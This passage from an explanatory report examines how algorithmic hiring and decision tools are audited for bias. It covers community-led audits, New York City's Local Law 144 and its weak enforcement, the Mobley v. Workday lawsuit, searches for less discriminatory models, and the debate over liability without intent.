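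Machine learning can also create groups that nobody had thought of. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter discusses people whom algorithms group by behaviour, such as dog owners or users of a particular web browser. Many of these groups have no history of oppression and do not correlate with any protected attribute, so existing law mostly doesn't protect them. Wachter thinks they deserve protection anyway. One traditional reason for protecting race and sex is that people can't change them, or shouldn't have to. An applicant could easily change browser, but has no reason to without knowing that the browser matters. The model's owner may not know either, and the next version of the model may rely on something else. In practice, the applicant has as little control over being in the group as over a trait fixed at birth.

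One objection to giving every group a right to equal results is that every prediction sorts people into groups and treats some of them worse. For example, a lender that gives lower scores to people who have missed payments disadvantages them as a group. If every group had this right, lenders could not assess risk at all, and a court would have no principled way to choose among millions of possible groups.

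This is a decisive objection to requiring equal selection rates for all groups, but Wachter's argument does not depend on that requirement. A law could instead require lenders and employers to use stable criteria that applicants can find out about and that have an intelligible connection to the decision. Missed payments would easily meet that standard, but the choice of browser probably would not. Lenders might have to give up some accurate predictors that they can't explain. Instead of comparing groups, auditors would have to find out which features affect decisions, which automated searches for unlisted factors already try to do.

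### Letting affected people choose what to examine

Auditors can ask the people affected by a system which groups and harms to look for. The Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes audits in which community members begin by identifying a system that worries them. Consulting those affected is especially useful for groups that rarely appear in records, such as gay or transgender people, because participants can describe a problem without anyone having to list the group's members.

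For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) held a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer participants at a European machine-learning conference. Each group of four spent 30 minutes on one scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a chatbot funded by personalised advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, or the work of labelling hateful posts. Participants used a worksheet to look for harms at each stage of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the result.

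The group with the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit". If the people who label the training images consider a drag performance more obscene than a similar performance by someone else, the filter will learn to remove drag performances. Comparing error rates would miss this, because the comparison would count those removals as correct. The health-care algorithm had a similar fault in its label, which researchers found by comparing the label with diagnoses. No equivalent measurement exists for obscenity, so an auditor has to ask whose judgement the label represents.

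The workshop is weak evidence about how common such harms are. The scenarios were hypothetical, and because the organisers chose them, the participants had limited say in what to examine. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar conclusions. They also acknowledge that, without an ordinary audit for comparison, they cannot show that participants found anything such an audit would have missed.

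Laypeople also overlook groups. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people recruited online to assess descriptions of government systems and name the groups that each system might harm. On average, participants named 52% of the groups the researchers expected. They usually noticed risks linked to race, but only half of those linked to gender and 29% of those linked to being a parent. But the researchers' own list is open to question. Participants sometimes named sexual orientation, which the researchers had not listed for any of the 13 systems and so counted as a false positive. Many participants also wanted developers to prioritize poorer people, whom an audit based on legal categories would leave out.

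The participants in that study did not have to live with the systems they assessed. People who do may notice more, but they can also trust a system too much, or accept a stereotype because it seems realistic, as some reviewers of the simulated characters did. In Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), *All Eyes on the Ranker*, 21 people examined a search engine and noticed that its results for "famous doctor" were mostly European men, although the results scored perfectly on a standard measure of relevance. But after seeing the system perform well, most of them accepted a result the researchers had planted in a later search, until the researchers pressed them to look again. A routine count by sex would also have revealed the shortage of women, so the participants helped mainly by suggesting what to count.

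Few developers consult people who are affected by their system but don't use it. In a survey by Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, 32% of respondents said their system affected such people, but only 11% had involved any of them.

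## Required audits and court cases

Researchers and journalists carried out most of the audits described so far, usually without any power to make a company cooperate. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, identifies the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require them.

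### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using certain software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The law covers tools that produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a model's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally.

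The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The department does not approve auditors. An auditor counts as independent if they had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and neither work for nor have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to share, but only the employer is responsible for having one.

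For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The employer must publish the results on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

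Many tools score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's.

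The audit must normally use records of real applicants. These can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different types of jobs, but an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the city has not defined, the auditor may use test data instead. The city's only requirement for test data is that the published summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, which avoids the errors of surname-based methods but leaves out every applicant who did not report theirs.

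### What the ratios reveal

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The ratio for Asian women is therefore 0.33. An employer that published this figure would have complied with the law and could keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

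A low ratio can result from explicit, implicit or systemic bias, and the required calculations do not show which. They measure the raw gap between groups without accounting for applicants' qualifications, and they omit age and disability. They are only a minimum, and an auditor could add a paired test or compare equally qualified applicants, but the employer has no legal reason to pay for either.

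The results for small categories are hardly informative. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may exclude a category from the ratios if it has less than 2% of the applicants, as this one does, but the summary must give the reason and the category's selection rate.

Pooling can also hide disparities, because a vendor's tool can pass on average while failing for many individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics records. Even grouping those positions by occupation hid the disparities everywhere except in architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues think auditors should calculate a ratio for each position, as federal guidelines do, and point out that the city's example of a correct audit instead combines data from several employers.

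### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use a covered tool. Others may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit and prefer to keep it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, and "null compliance" is the study's name for this uncertainty.

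An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. If employers act on this incentive, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, from 31 organisations. More than half (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict *Null Compliance*, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does so is

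1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%.

Some audits provided little information about the tool. About 16% of the published reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the real tool treats anyone. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues also found apparently identical results in audits posted by different employers. They could not tell whether the employers had pooled their data or how much came from each.

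Missing answers are a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. To find out how much this could affect the ratios, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each one assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had rejected, or selected, all of them.

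In the city's example, a selection tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the ratio of the two rates is 0.84. The tool also assesses 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

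That range is unrealistically wide, because the unknown applicants will not all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, about 38 would be Black. The ratio could then be from 0.77 to 0.94, so even under this milder assumption the example might fail the four-fifths rule. Among the real audits that reported how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one.

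### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These included doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they had used. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

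The 17 potential violations are unproven. But the comparison probably understates non-compliance, because the sample of 32 included only companies that researchers had already identified as having published audits.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the department's reply. The post comes from DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks that employers renew their audits each year and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations that nobody has reported or to investigate all 17 potential problems. It said that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.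 The second reason is weak because an agency that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, would have little evidence either way.

In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described stricter enforcement as possible if the department carried out the recommendations. Meanwhile, the city council has passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

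### Mobley v. Workday

New York's law makes employers responsible, not vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent American lawsuit over AI hiring tools, applicants sued the vendor instead. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, brought the case in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him.

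The applicants' theory covers both implicit and systemic bias. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, so it favours people who resemble those already hired. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have signalled his race. Some rejections came within hours, which they consider a sign that no one had read the applications. In a later complaint, they alleged that the software uses gaps in employment and medical leave, which can indicate illnesses such as cancer.

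Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. If true, that would rule out one form of explicit bias, but it would not address the allegations about Morehouse and career gaps, which concern proxies.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can sue, on what grounds, and whether they can sue together.

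| Question | Ruling so far |
|---|---|
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | The judge dismissed these claims in July 2024 |
| Can a vendor be liable for a disparate impact? | The claims can proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent |
| Can job applicants, and not just employees, bring disparate-impact claims about age? | Yes, the judge ruled in March 2026; two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the opposite |
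| Can applicants also use California law? | Yes, the judge ruled in June 2026, because Workday has its headquarters there |
| Can older applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally yes, since May 2025; Workday now wants the judge to reverse this |

The question of agency matters most for the industry. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the applicants want to hold Workday liable as an agent to which employers delegated part of their hiring, rather than as an employer itself. If this theory succeeds, one lawsuit could address a tool that hundreds of employers share. An applicant who had to sue each employer separately would find it much harder to prove a pattern of discrimination.

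In July 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. So the disagreement with the other appeals courts remains unresolved.

The group claim concerns age. In May 2025, Lin allowed the applicants' lawyers to notify people aged 40 and over whom Workday's system had not recommended, and to invite them to join. She found that Mobley had "substantially alleged" a unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to score and sort applicants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In a passage quoted by MLex, she reasoned that this could be proved or disproved for all the applicants together, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. The decision was the first of two steps. After both sides have exchanged evidence, a court reconsiders whether the applicants can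 proceed as a group, under a stricter standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

### The motion to break up the group

That second step began in September 2026, when the applicants asked for permission to represent everyone affected by the alleged discrimination on grounds of race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

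Workday mainly argues that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed most of the 15,000 people in the case. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says that 112 of the employers these people applied to had enabled a feature and nearly 500 had not.

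If those figures are right, they are a serious problem for the group, because the tool cannot have harmed people who applied to employers that never switched it on. They are less damaging to the claim itself, because the judge could narrow the group to people who applied to the 112 employers.

Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled a feature. That comparison is weak evidence about the tools. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so nearly all of them will report rejection or silence even if the tools made rejection far more likely. To measure the tools' effect, an auditor would need to compare outcomes between employers that had enabled the feature and employers that hadn't, counting all applicants, including those who got the job.

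The applicants' most awkward problem is that the data they obtained do not include age. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The people who joined the case can state their own ages, but an outcome audit must also compare their results with those of younger applicants. The lawyers might estimate age from graduation dates or first jobs, but this would introduce errors like those that come from inferring race. Alternatively, they could run a paired test on Workday's software, changing only the dates on a résumé. This would not require age records, but it would detect only a direct effect of the dates.

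### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if a tool is necessary for the business, applicants can win a Title VII case by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. Finding an alternative to a traditional hiring test could mean designing a new exam, but a developer can train hundreds of alternative machine-learning models in a day.

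Models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different gaps between groups, as the bar exam data showed. A developer can search for fairer alternatives by changing the features, the label, the weights on the training data or the cut-off, then measuring each version's performance and the gap it produces.

Deciding what counts as equally effective is difficult. The warehouse company's model, for example, leads it to interview 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose 80% of the people the model recommends would make good supervisors. An alternative uses a short practical exercise instead of years of shift leadership. The company would then interview 56 men and 25 women, a ratio of 0.89, and 79% of those interviewed would make good supervisors.

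Before a court could decide whether a difference of one percentage point between models matters, someone would have to establish that the difference is one point and not six. With performance records for 500 people chosen by each model, the margin of error on the difference is about five points. Reducing it to one point would take records for about 12,000 people per model. Few employers have that many, and employers usually have none for people they rejected.

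The result of the search therefore depends on the searcher's resources. A vendor has the training data, the computing power and the records of many clients. An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read scores cannot retrain the model, so the auditor can propose an alternative but not test it. Since the law makes the applicants prove that an alternative exists, a lack of data favours the employer. A rule requiring the developer to search for alternatives and record what it tried would put the burden on the party with the means to meet it.

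A larger search is also more likely to find a model that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose a developer tries 20 alternatives that are no fairer than the original, and chance moves each measured gap up or down by about two points. The best of the 20 will look nearly four points fairer on average. The developer can avoid this mistake by testing the chosen model on applicants who were not part of the search.

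This argument will not help the older applicants in *Mobley* with their federal age claim. To defend itself under federal age discrimination law, an employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a better alternative existed. The argument could matter for the claims about race and sex.

### The law in December 2026

The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its hiring guidelines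 continued this policy.

Private cases such as *Mobley* continue, but the agencies' positions can influence them. When Lin ruled that job applicants could bring age discrimination claims, she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation of the law persuasive. A future judge might give that interpretation less weight if the EEOC abandoned it. New York City's audits are less exposed to federal changes. The city modelled its impact ratio on the federal guidelines but wrote the formula into its own rules, so employers will still have to calculate it if the guidelines disappear.

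Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. It also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, though they are only one of many possible proxies. Employers must tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules for doing so, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

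Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will require employers to tell applicants and employees what an automated tool is for, what personal data it analyses and where the data come from. It will not require an audit. Using an automated tool will be no defence against a discrimination claim, but courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This could give employers better incentives than New York's law does, because an employer that has looked for problems and corrected them could use the evidence in its favour. The effect on incentives will largely depend on how courts treat an employer that found a disparity and did nothing.

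The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk requirements to December 2027. Europe's older laws against indirect discrimination still apply, whether a person or a model made the decision, and do not require proof of intent.

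### Should a company be liable without intent?

The best argument for liability without intent is that models often discriminate without anyone intending it. A developer can train a model on past decisions without wanting or expecting it to disadvantage anyone. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, so if American law covered only intentional discrimination, the federal case would have ended in 2024 without anyone examining what the software does. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, the retirement organisation, made a similar point in support of the applicants. AARP warned that if the law did not protect applicants from unintentional discrimination, millions of older people would be affected as algorithmic screening spreads.

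Liability for discriminatory results also gives companies a reason to prevent harm that they could otherwise ignore. If liability requires intent, a vendor is fairly safe if it never compares selection rates, but it creates evidence against itself if it measures a disparity and keeps selling the tool. Liability for results can discourage measurement too, as New York's missing audits suggest. Under either rule, legal protection for companies that test their tools and act on the findings would reduce that problem.

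Opponents have a fair point about responsibility, since an impact ratio can fall below 0.8 because of unequal schooling or who happened to apply. A small employer may not be able to afford an expert to show that its test predicts performance, so it might settle a weak claim, or give up the software and return to unaided human judgement. That could leave applicants worse off, because people can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, and their decisions are harder to audit.

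The Office of Legal Counsel objects that fear of liability leads employers to adjust decisions by race. A company using software can often narrow a racial gap without doing so, for example by correcting a badly chosen label like the health-care algorithm's. The harder case is a developer that trains 100 models and picks one partly because it selects more Black applicants. Opponents can call that a racial choice. Defenders can answer that the developer chooses before anyone has applied, so no one loses a result they had already earned, as firefighters did when New Haven discarded their exam results.

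That answer is persuasive when the alternative predicts performance just as well, because no employer has a legitimate interest in keeping the version that excludes more people. It is much weaker when the alternative predicts performance noticeably less well, because some applicants would lose out to people less able to do the work. Title VII's three-step test already makes roughly this distinction, which addresses much of the objection about responsibility without requiring proof of motive.
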